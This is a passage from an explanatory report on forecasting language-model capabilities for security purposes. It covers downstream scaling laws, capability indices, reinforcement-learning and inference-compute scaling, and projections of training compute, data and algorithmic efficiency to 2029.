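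That second curve is often unusable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell by turns, scattered widely, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly. The tasks were well-known benchmarks, so an odd selection does not explain the result.

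Lourie and colleagues also found that the trend could depend on seemingly minor choices. To compare models trained on different data, researchers have to measure their loss on the same text. On one question-answering task, models trained on the RedPajama collection seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when that text came from the web, but later when it was computer code. Lourie and colleagues also compared two research groups' results on ten tasks, and three of the tasks followed visibly different trends. Scores on a test of common-sense reasoning went up and down in one group's results and improved smoothly in the other's, perhaps partly because the groups had offered different numbers of answer choices.

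Some of this irregularity probably comes from the models rather than the tasks. On one benchmark, one group found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss, while a trend appeared across the other group's wider range. Many of the models were also small, and a small model scoring near chance on a hard task will produce noisy results, however larger models might perform. Lourie and colleagues say their finding applies to current practice and may change with better methods. For now, a forecaster should check that a task scales predictably before extrapolating it, and should not assume that a curve for one benchmark holds for a similar one. Consistent with this, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss almost exactly but its task scores only in part.

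### Scaling laws from published models

A two-stage fit needs a series of models trained in the same way, and few groups outside the large developers can afford one. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead used about 100 models that other people had already trained. But developers differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, so their models' scores do not follow a single curve when plotted against compute.

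Ruan and colleagues get around this by placing a small set of general capabilities, S, between compute and scores. For each family of models, such as the Llama-2 series, S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with a slope and starting level particular to that family. The link from S to a task is the same for all families:

ln(success rate / failure rate) = βS + α.

Each task has its own constants α and β. The left side is the log-odds of success, which can take any value, while the success rate must stay between 0% and 100%. Plotting the success rate against S therefore gives an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid.

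A sigmoid can make steady progress look like a jump. If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, and each step up in general capability adds 1 to the log-odds of success, the next five steps raise the success rate to 13%, 28%, 51%, 74% and 89%. Someone who tested only the first and last models would see a jump from 5% to 89%.

To estimate S, the team collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They then looked for a few combinations of scores that explain most of the differences between models. The strongest combination, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the top three explained about 97%. The other two put more weight on reasoning and on programming. Within each family, the strongest combination rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute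 (R² above 0.9).

Ruan and colleagues used these measures to predict several results they had held back. Using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, they forecast performance on tasks that others had called emergent. They also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, which uses tools and acts over several steps. Programming ability contributed most to that prediction. This is encouraging for forecasting in cybersecurity, where the important tasks are also agentic and depend on code.

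The method is less useful for predicting when models will gain an ability than these successes suggest. Predicting GPT-4's agent scores required its scores on simpler benchmarks, which can be measured only after the model is trained. For an untrained model, the forecaster has to estimate S from compute, and the slope of that relation is unknown for a new model family. The researchers' 2024 data also come from before developers began using large amounts of compute to train models to reason. That training may have changed how scores on simple benchmarks relate to performance on long tasks.

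### The best attainable score for a given compute

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, examine how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute when they use the post-training methods of the time. This approach suits security forecasts because the strongest model matters more than the average one.

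They drew on about 5,000 existing checkpoints, or saved versions of models, and tested more than 2,000 others themselves. For each of six benchmarks they fitted a capability boundary, a sigmoid curve placed so that 98% of models with a given amount of compute should score below it. They chose 98% instead of the top score so that a few outliers would not determine the curve. Then they divided the older models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, fitted the boundary to one period and checked it against the next. The boundary has held if 98% of the newer models still score below it, and the coverage error is the difference between the actual percentage and 98%.

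| Benchmark | What it tests | Estimated boundary at 10^24 FLOP | Did the boundary hold for newer models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Mixed hard reasoning | 70% | Yes, within 2 points |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Yes, within 2 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 56% | Yes, within 2 points |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Yes, within 2 points |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% | Less well in the earliest test |
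| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% | No, it kept moving up |

A coverage error within two points can hide a poor fit. If 4% of the newer models beat a boundary that only 2% should beat, the error is two points, but twice as many models as intended are above the line. A boundary far above every model also has an error of only two points, because it covers 100% of models instead of the intended 98%. Zhang and colleagues therefore report a second measure that penalises curves for being too far from the data, and it also stayed stable on the four tasks. Averaged over all six benchmarks and the three tests on newer models, the sigmoid's coverage error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute, so taking compute into account reduced the error by only 1.4 points.

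The tests also stayed within the range of compute that the older models covered. They show that a boundary can hold for later models with similar compute, but not whether it holds for runs ten or a hundred times larger, which is what a forecaster of frontier models needs to know. The team did fit the same kind of curve to the GPQA scores of closed frontier models with available compute figures. It described the scores about as well as a more flexible curve did, but this was a fit to existing models, not a forecast.

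Mathematics is the most interesting case because its boundary moved without any increase in compute. The team estimated that, between the start and end of their combined data, the best attainable score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Unrefined base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics, so most of the gain in mathematics seems to come from what developers do after pretraining. Leaked test questions could also have inflated the mathematics scores. In a separate check on 90 frontier models, Zhang and colleagues found no clear sign of this on a 2025 competition, though they could not exclude a modest effect.

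Cybersecurity probably behaves more like mathematics than like MMLU-Pro, since in both fields developers can train models on tasks that can be checked automatically. Written biology questions depend more on stored knowledge. If so, a boundary fitted to compute would go out of date quickly in cybersecurity but might last longer for written biology tests. Zhang and colleagues did not test either domain, so I am inferring this from similarities between the tasks.

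### Forecasting tasks that models still fail

Every method so far needs models that at least sometimes succeed. If the small models in a series all score zero, many curves fit their scores equally well but predict very different scores for the larger models. This problem is common in security forecasting, because governments want to know about a dangerous ability before any model has it.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the tasks easier by a measured amount. They give the model part of a worked solution, either the opening portion or the whole text with some words masked. With half the solution in front of it, a model that fails a problem outright may succeed some of the time, and its success rate rises smoothly as the hint grows. In simplified form, their law is

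ln(success rate / failure rate) = β₁C + β₂H + β₃,

where C is the logarithm of compute (or of model size) and H is the size of the hint. Hints and compute can thus stand in for each other. Suppose that a tenfold increase in compute adds 1.5 to the log-odds and a complete solution adds 6. Half a solution then helps as much as a hundred times the compute. The researchers fit the law to small models at every level of hint, and set H to zero to forecast how a large model will do without help. The full version also allows for a minimum score and for a ceiling below 100%.

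Their cleanest test used Delphi, an open series of models trained by one recipe at steadily increasing scale, on a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Here they gave hints differently, by letting a stronger model that had seen the solution influence each token. From models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, they predicted the score of a model trained with a thousand times more compute to within 3 percentage points of the true 25.9%. An ordinary fit to the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families, on this benchmark and two harder ones, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, an ordinary fit to two small models forecast a score close to 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

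These results are strong for a task on which small models show almost no ability, but they depend on careful measurement. When the team used only one training run at most levels of compute instead of averaging several, the mean error on Delphi rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Delphi was the only true series among the five families, since the others were commercial releases whose training may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't see.

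A larger gap for dangerous capabilities is that the method has not yet been shown to predict when a model will first succeed at a task that no existing model can do. The main results leave out any combination of model family and benchmark in which even the largest model scored zero without hints, so they only show that the method can predict when a family will begin to succeed on tasks its largest models can partly do. The method also needs a correct worked solution to each problem. Testers have these for known software flaws, but the highest thresholds in both domains concern novel attacks and novel weapons, for which no solution exists, and in biology writing one down could itself be hazardous.

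van Adrichem and colleagues did not try safety tests. They suggest that a tester could replay part of a successful attempt at a long task and let the model finish it. In a cyber exercise, that could mean starting the model inside a network that someone has already entered, and measuring how much of a head start each generation needs. Hints might save money too. On sets of very similar models, one hinted attempt per problem ranked them about as accurately as five ordinary attempts, and van Adrichem and colleagues put the cost of a single attempt at AISI's simulated network attacks at $3,000 to $5,000.

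### One index for many benchmarks

Individual benchmarks saturate, often within a year or two, so a long trend has to join old tests to new ones. Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It gives each model a single capability value and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and chooses these numbers so that a sigmoid curve reproduces the known scores as closely as possible:

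expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

Models don't all need to have taken the same tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an index value of 135 should score about 12%, one at 145 should score 50%, and one at 150 should score about 73%. The scale is arbitrary, so a value of 150 is meaningful only in comparison with other values.

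GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 scored 142 in December 2024, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later Epoch estimate, using data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra's score of 167, reported in Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), implies a rise of about 16 points a year since GPT-5. On this measure, progress has been fast and fairly steady for two years, with no clear sign of further acceleration or a slowdown. At 15 points a year, scores on the example benchmark would rise from 12% to 73% in a year.

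The index is based on the assumption that one number describes a model well. Ruan and colleagues found that this is nearly true, since a single combination of benchmark scores explained almost 80% of the variance between models. But the remaining 20% matters for questions about one domain. Because standard deviation is the square root of variance, scores on a typical benchmark still vary by about 45% of their original standard deviation among models with the same general level. The study also used general benchmarks, none of which measured attacks on networks or laboratory work.

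Progress over time can also differ between benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the best attainable score of a 13-billion-parameter model rose by 91 points in competition mathematics but by 37 on MMLU-Pro. An index that averaged such benchmarks would understate progress on one and overstate it on the other, and its rate would depend on how many tests of each kind it contained. Because developers concentrate their training on areas such as coding, an index with many coding tests will rise even if practical biology stands still. One number can mislead even within a single domain, as AISI's contrasting results on biology questions and plasmid design show. The ECI is a good check on whether general progress is continuing at its recent pace, but a forecast for cybersecurity or biology needs tests from that domain, which may follow a different trend.

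## Counting compute spent after pretraining

The laws that link compute to loss count only pretraining compute. Until late 2024, that left out very little. Then OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. It needed extra compute for a further stage of training that rewards correct answers, and for generating the intermediate steps each time it was used.

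The Chinchilla formula has no term for compute spent after pretraining, so it would predict the same loss for o1 as for its base model. But *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, reports that OpenAI's launch chart showed o1's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rising from about 20% to 80% as its reasoning compute grew a hundredfold. Ord also says growth in pretraining had stalled by then.

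### Training on answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the better attempts more likely. Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem 16 times and gets it right four times. The average score is 0.25, so in the simplest version each correct attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one a weight of −0.25. If all 16 attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, all 16 fail 72% of the time (0.98^16). Reinforcement learning therefore works best on problems that the model can already sometimes solve.

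Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a scaling law for this stage. The team, mostly at Meta, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time, largely on training a model with 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. They tested it on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection and fitted an S-shaped curve to its success rate:

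R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting success rate, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the success rate is halfway between R₀ and A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

For example, a model with a starting score of 20%, a ceiling of 60%, a C_mid of 10,000 processor-hours and a B of 1 reaches 40% after 10,000 hours, 56% after 100,000 and just under 60% after a million. The first tenfold increase adds 16 points and the second adds three.

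The ceiling matters most for a long projection because more compute cannot raise performance above it. Khatri and colleagues found that some technical choices raised the ceiling. In one experiment, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. Other choices, such as the order in which the model saw the problems, mostly changed how fast it approached the ceiling. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the small model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A plateau in one training run therefore reflects the limit of that model, data and recipe, and another developer may well get past it.

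For their largest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours and correctly predicted the success rate up to 100,000. For the larger model, they fitted it to the first 16,000 hours and predicted up to 45,000. These results are good, but they extend the curve by factors of only two and about three, whereas OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss covered a factor of 10,000. The main test problems also resembled the training problems, and the team left tasks with many steps and tools to later work.

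The ceiling is hard to estimate before the curve starts to flatten. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that most training runs stop long before that point, and that a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits them about as well as the S-shaped curve. Both predicted results reliably at up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliably in coding and planning. In the illustration above, the model scores 29% at 3,000 hours and 50% at 30,000. A straight line through those points predicts 82% at a million hours, while the S-shaped curve predicts 60%. Cybersecurity depends heavily on coding and planning, so forecasters have little basis yet for choosing between the two.

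### Repeated attempts and longer ones

A user can also spend more compute after training is over, for instance by running the model again and again on the same task. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 2%, ten attempts give an 18% chance of success, 35 give about 51%, and 100 give about 87%. An attacker who could make a hundred attempts would usually succeed, even though a test that allowed only one would score this model at 2%.

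The formula requires the attempts to be independent, each with the same chance of success. A benchmark average can hide large differences between tasks. If a model has a 4% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the other half, its average is still 2%, but it will solve only 49% of the tasks with a hundred attempts at each.

Someone also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. This is easy in a capture-the-flag exercise, because the player either has the hidden text or doesn't. Someone with a hundred laboratory protocols and no way to judge them would have to pick one, which would still have a 2% chance of working. Testing them all would take a hundred experiments. Even in cybersecurity, the formula can overestimate the chance of success in a live attack, since a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

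The most thorough measurements of both kinds of extra effort come from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI-led study by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026). They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, on five benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at every task, with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When the text grew too long for the model to process at once, the software replaced earlier parts with a summary. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts they were told whether each answer was right, and in the other half they were told only that it had been received.

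The table shows the average gain from raising the token budget from the usual level to the tested one. The last column compares one attempt using the whole tested budget with ten attempts sharing it, where a task counts as solved if any of the ten succeeds.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from splitting it ten ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
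| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 2.8 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 18.9 points |
| TerminalBench | Work on a command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 6.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 2.8 points |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 28.3 points |

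The gains in software engineering were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. The average gain on FrontierMath is uncertain because gains varied widely between models and the test had only 12 problems. HealthBench gives partial credit, so its two gains are not on the same scale as the others. The study also drew on AISI's earlier cyber tests, in which all ten models' scores on the capture-the-flag tasks were still rising at 50 million tokens.

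Results on Humanity's Last Exam show that repeated attempts at a question can be far from independent. A single long attempt solved 41.7% of the questions, and ten shorter ones solved 60.6%. If every attempt had an independent 41.7% chance of solving each question, ten attempts would have solved more than 99%. The shorter attempts were probably weaker, but many questions must also have been beyond the models' ability regardless of the number of attempts.

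On the same benchmark, resubmitting answers added 25 points when models were told whether their answers were right, and nine points when they weren't. Even the nine-point gain is generous, because the researchers counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

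Later models made better use of large budgets. They solved a wider range of tasks on all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, including the capture-the-flag tasks, and solved them more consistently on five. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore understate progress, while a trend can exaggerate it if each new model gets a larger budget than the last. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at equal budgets, over a wide range of budgets.

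### How much of the gain comes from longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning may make a model better at every length of answer, which gives users the improvement at little extra cost, or it may mainly let the model benefit from longer answers, which users pay for each time. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord tried to separate the two effects by comparing Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier model that he assumed was its base. He estimated how much better than the earlier model the reasoning model would do if its answers were just as short, and attributed the rest of its gain to length.

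| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Practice version of AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH Level 5, the longer answers used about 30 times as many tokens. Two Epoch AI researchers had attributed only about half the gain to length, using the same data. Their baseline was the reasoning model with its hidden reasoning switched off, which still wrote about twice as much as the earlier model. Ord corrected for this. His estimate covers one pair of models from one company. It also doesn't mean that reinforcement learning was unimportant, since the earlier model had not learned to use such long answers productively.

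### Ord's case for a slowdown

Ord's argument for a slowdown starts from OpenAI's launch chart for o1. A hundredfold increase in reasoning compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, but a hundredfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training would take 10,000 times the compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 was consistent with this, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

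Developers could make such increases because they had started with so little compute for reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises total training compute by only 9%. But in July 2025 the developer xAI published a chart suggesting that its model Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord calculates that another tenfold increase from that point multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and later ones multiply it by almost ten.

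He also estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. This estimate is much less secure because it combines the slopes from the o1 chart with older estimates of how inference trades off against training, one of which comes from AI systems that play board games.

If more training becomes too expensive, longer reasoning is the main way left to turn extra compute into better performance, and users pay for it each time they run the model. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, 2025) examines costs using data from METR, a research group that measures a model's time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time). OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 per hour of human work replaced on tasks at the limit of its ability and $40 on the tasks where it was most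 economical, compared with $120 for a software engineer. Ord cautions that the OpenAI prices were estimates and may be several times too high.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, from February 2026, Ord forecast "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought that one or two more tenfold increases in reinforcement learning were still affordable, and that time horizons might keep rising in the meantime because METR's measure does not penalise high spending. He suggested that scaling might matter about half as much as before, not that progress would stop, and allowed that a new method could change this. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 figures, similarly forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending.

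### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes two points. One is that high costs will last. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, so the same score cost about a third as much despite the higher price per token. Epoch roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. If it falls tenfold each year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch notes that small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks, so costs may fall more slowly in real use.

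This doesn't contradict Ord's claim about the frontier. METR (2026) distinguishes between a model's score at a high level of spending and the spending needed to reach a fixed score. Getting the best scores can become more expensive while reaching a fixed score becomes cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running the best available model on three benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even though the price per token generally fell. In security, the cost at the frontier determines when a well-funded group could first use a dangerous ability, and how quickly the cost of that ability then falls determines how soon others could afford it.

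Epoch's second objection is that the evidence for the factor of 10,000 is thin, since it comes from a few points on OpenAI's charts, and better algorithms could have changed the slope since then. For example, Epoch cites Khatri and colleagues, whose training recipe improved more than twice as fast with compute as a common older one. If the slope doubled, a hundredfold increase in training compute would achieve what Ord says takes 10,000-fold, and reinforcement learning would scale just as well as longer reasoning does. But Khatri and colleagues' experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, and a steeper curve can still level off.

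Even a doubled slope might not prevent a slowdown. OpenAI released o3 seven months after announcing o1, using roughly ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute. On Ord's slope, a tenfold increase adds about 15 points in the middle of a benchmark's range. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A developer whose compute grew at that pace, and who could no longer shift much of it from other uses to reinforcement learning, would need two and a half years for the next tenfold increase. With twice the slope, it would gain 30 points in that time, or 12 a year, which is about half the earlier pace. To avoid slowing down, it would need algorithms that kept improving or a growing share of the world's chips.

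### What the 2026 results can test

There was no clear slowdown by the autumn of 2026. In figures updated on 5 November, Epoch AI (2026) still estimated that its capabilities index was rising by 14 points a year. This is evidence against a sharp slowdown in 2026, but Ord expected only a slight one that year. The index also doesn't adjust for what each score cost, so higher spending alone could keep it rising for a while.

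Comparing models at equal token budgets is a harder test of the view that recent progress comes mostly from longer reasoning. McFadyen and colleagues found that later models generally did better at the same large budgets and, on four of the six benchmarks, needed fewer tokens for the tasks they solved. Epoch AI reports that models' ability to reason without writing out any steps appears to be growing exponentially, and that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be the cause. So, at least until March 2026, models were improving in ways that longer answers can't explain. But tokens from different models don't cost the same, and neither result shows how much training compute the improvement took, which is what Ord expects to run short.

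METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) proposes a more direct measure of cost, the budget above which people become more cost-effective than AI agents. Its first example is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. In earlier METR tests, agents often beat people on simple, cheap tasks but fell behind as budgets grew, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. If Ord is right, top scores in 2027 may still rise, but the gains between model generations at equal cost should shrink.

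## Projecting compute, data and efficiency to 2029

A scaling law predicts loss from inputs, so a forecast for 2029 starts with estimates of how much compute developers will use, how much data they can find and how much their algorithms will improve.

### Training compute

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November. On another page, Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of four to six times a year. It also lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Three more years of fivefold growth would multiply compute by 125, while growth at the ends of that interval would multiply it by 64 or 216.

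Some models have fallen below the trend. Earlier GPT releases were each roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining compute to keep up. GPT-5 instead used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI was concentrating on post-training, and expected the company to return to larger runs once it had worked out how to scale post-training.

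These figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5, including the experiments behind it, probably took more compute than GPT-4.5. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that final runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A company that uses most of its research compute for other work can quickly enlarge its next final run, so one small model is weak evidence of a slowdown.

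Part of this growth can't continue, however, because it comes from longer training runs. Runs were getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth in compute to this. Epoch considers runs much longer than a year unlikely. If runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth falls from 4.8 times a year to 3.4 times using the 1.4 figure, or 2.8 times using the one-third figure.

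### Money, chips and power

Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance every year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the observed annual growth in compute. Costs rose more slowly in older data. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that they had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. If chips keep improving at the same pace and compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the successor to a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $38 billion in three years. If compute only doubles each year, the successor will cost about $2.4 billion.

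The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023 and slower than the computing power used in the largest training runs. Given how fast chips are improving, spending on them must be rising by about 70% a year. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year while sales grow 2.5-fold, a run that takes 5% of new computing power today would take 40% in three years, and developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers. The sales figures already reflect any current shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory AI chips need, but a worse shortage would reduce sales.

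Forecasters can anticipate some of the growth in compute from data centres already under construction. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, enough power for about a million American homes, takes about two years to build, so companies must already be working on most of the largest sites of 2028. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

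An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might use 40% of that. At that rate, 100 days of training on all of Colossus 2 would provide about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times as much as Grok 4 used, and 100 days at Hyperion would provide about 1.3 × 10^28. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would reach 2.8 × 10^28 FLOP by January 2028, which would take about seven months at Hyperion or a run spread over several sites. If it doubled each year, it would reach only 2.8 × 10^27, which Colossus 2 could supply in under two months. Fivefold growth looks difficult but possible until early 2028, while doubling would probably mean developers had chosen to use their chips for something else.

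Local opposition could delay later sites. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Human text and synthetic data

The Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives a rough idea of how much text future runs would need. If half of Grok 4's compute went to pretraining, it could train a model with 1.4 trillion parameters on 29 trillion tokens. The best amount of data grows as the square root of compute, so if compute grew fivefold each year for three years, a run would need about 11 times as much text, or 320 trillion tokens. If compute doubled each year instead, a run would need about 80 trillion. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Fivefold annual growth would therefore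 use up a stock of about 300 trillion tokens by about 2028 or 2029, and sooner if developers train smaller models on more tokens.

Developers can supplement human text with synthetic data, which is text that models generate. For example, a model can write many solutions to a programming problem, and automated tests can filter out the ones that don't work. Results in biology are harder to check, so a shortage of human text could slow progress there more than in cybersecurity.

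Cunningham and colleagues expect better filtering of pretraining text to give only a one-time boost, but they think the supply of post-training data could keep growing, partly because AI systems may help produce it. They found hardly any estimates of what developers spend on data, so forecasters have no spending trend to extrapolate.

### Why estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If developers can match last year's result with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled.

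Researchers usually estimate gains in algorithmic efficiency by working out how much improvement the extra compute should have brought and crediting the rest to better algorithms. Suppose compute rises 25-fold in two years, but performance improves as much as a 225-fold rise would have achieved with the old methods. The remaining factor of 9 (225 ÷ 25) is an efficiency gain of 3 times a year. Any error in the compute figure directly causes an error in the efficiency figure, and developers have published little about the compute behind models released since 2024.

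Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers hold fixed. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI looked only at pretraining in 2024 and found an efficiency gain of about 3 times a year. Over a longer period, the compute needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Estimates that include post-training are higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite one of 3.5 times a year and another, from Epoch in February 2026, of 10 times. Epoch's December 2025 paper on the method behind its capabilities index measured efficiency by benchmark performance instead of loss, and also produced higher estimates than earlier work.

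The highest estimates, 16 to 60 times a year, come from a December 2025 analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI. The analysis estimates catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls after a frontier model first reaches it. Later developers can train on a stronger model's answers or copy its methods, so they need far less compute than the first developer did. The catch-up rate is the right one for estimating when a less well-funded group could train a model with a dangerous ability, but it is too high for projecting the frontier, because the leading developer has no stronger model to learn from.

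Efficiency gains also depend on the size of the run. Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that pretraining became 1.5 times more efficient a year at small scale but 2.5 times at frontier scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. As long as A is smaller than T, doubling A doubles capability. Once A overtakes T, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up. Real progress is probably less extreme, but a slowdown in compute could still reduce the benefit of new algorithms, so it's risky to forecast the two separately.

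### Effective compute in three cases

Each year's growth in effective compute is the growth in training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. The last column of the table converts the three-year growth into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that a tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points.

| Case | Compute growth per year | Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute after three years | Points added to the ECI |
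|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower compute | 2× | 3× | 216× | 35 |
| Compute on trend | 5× | 3× | about 3,400× | 53 |
| Compute on trend, faster algorithms | 5× | 6× | 27,000× | 66 |

Efficiency is a larger source of uncertainty than compute, even without the catch-up figures. Compute matters more within the table's ranges, where raising its growth from 2 to 5 times a year multiplies the result by about 16, while raising the efficiency gain from 3 to 6 times a year multiplies it by 8. But published estimates of the efficiency gain for the whole process extend to 10 times a year, and replacing 3 with 10 multiplies the result by 37.

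The index provides a rough check on these totals. At its recent rate of 14 points a year, it would rise 42 points in three years, which falls between the case with slower compute and the case with compute on trend. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 15 points, that rate corresponds to effective compute growing about 8.6 times a year. Algorithms would then have contributed a factor of 1.7 a year if training compute grew fivefold, or 4.3 if it grew twofold. A forecaster who combines the highest estimates of compute growth and efficiency may therefore be counting some of the same progress twice.

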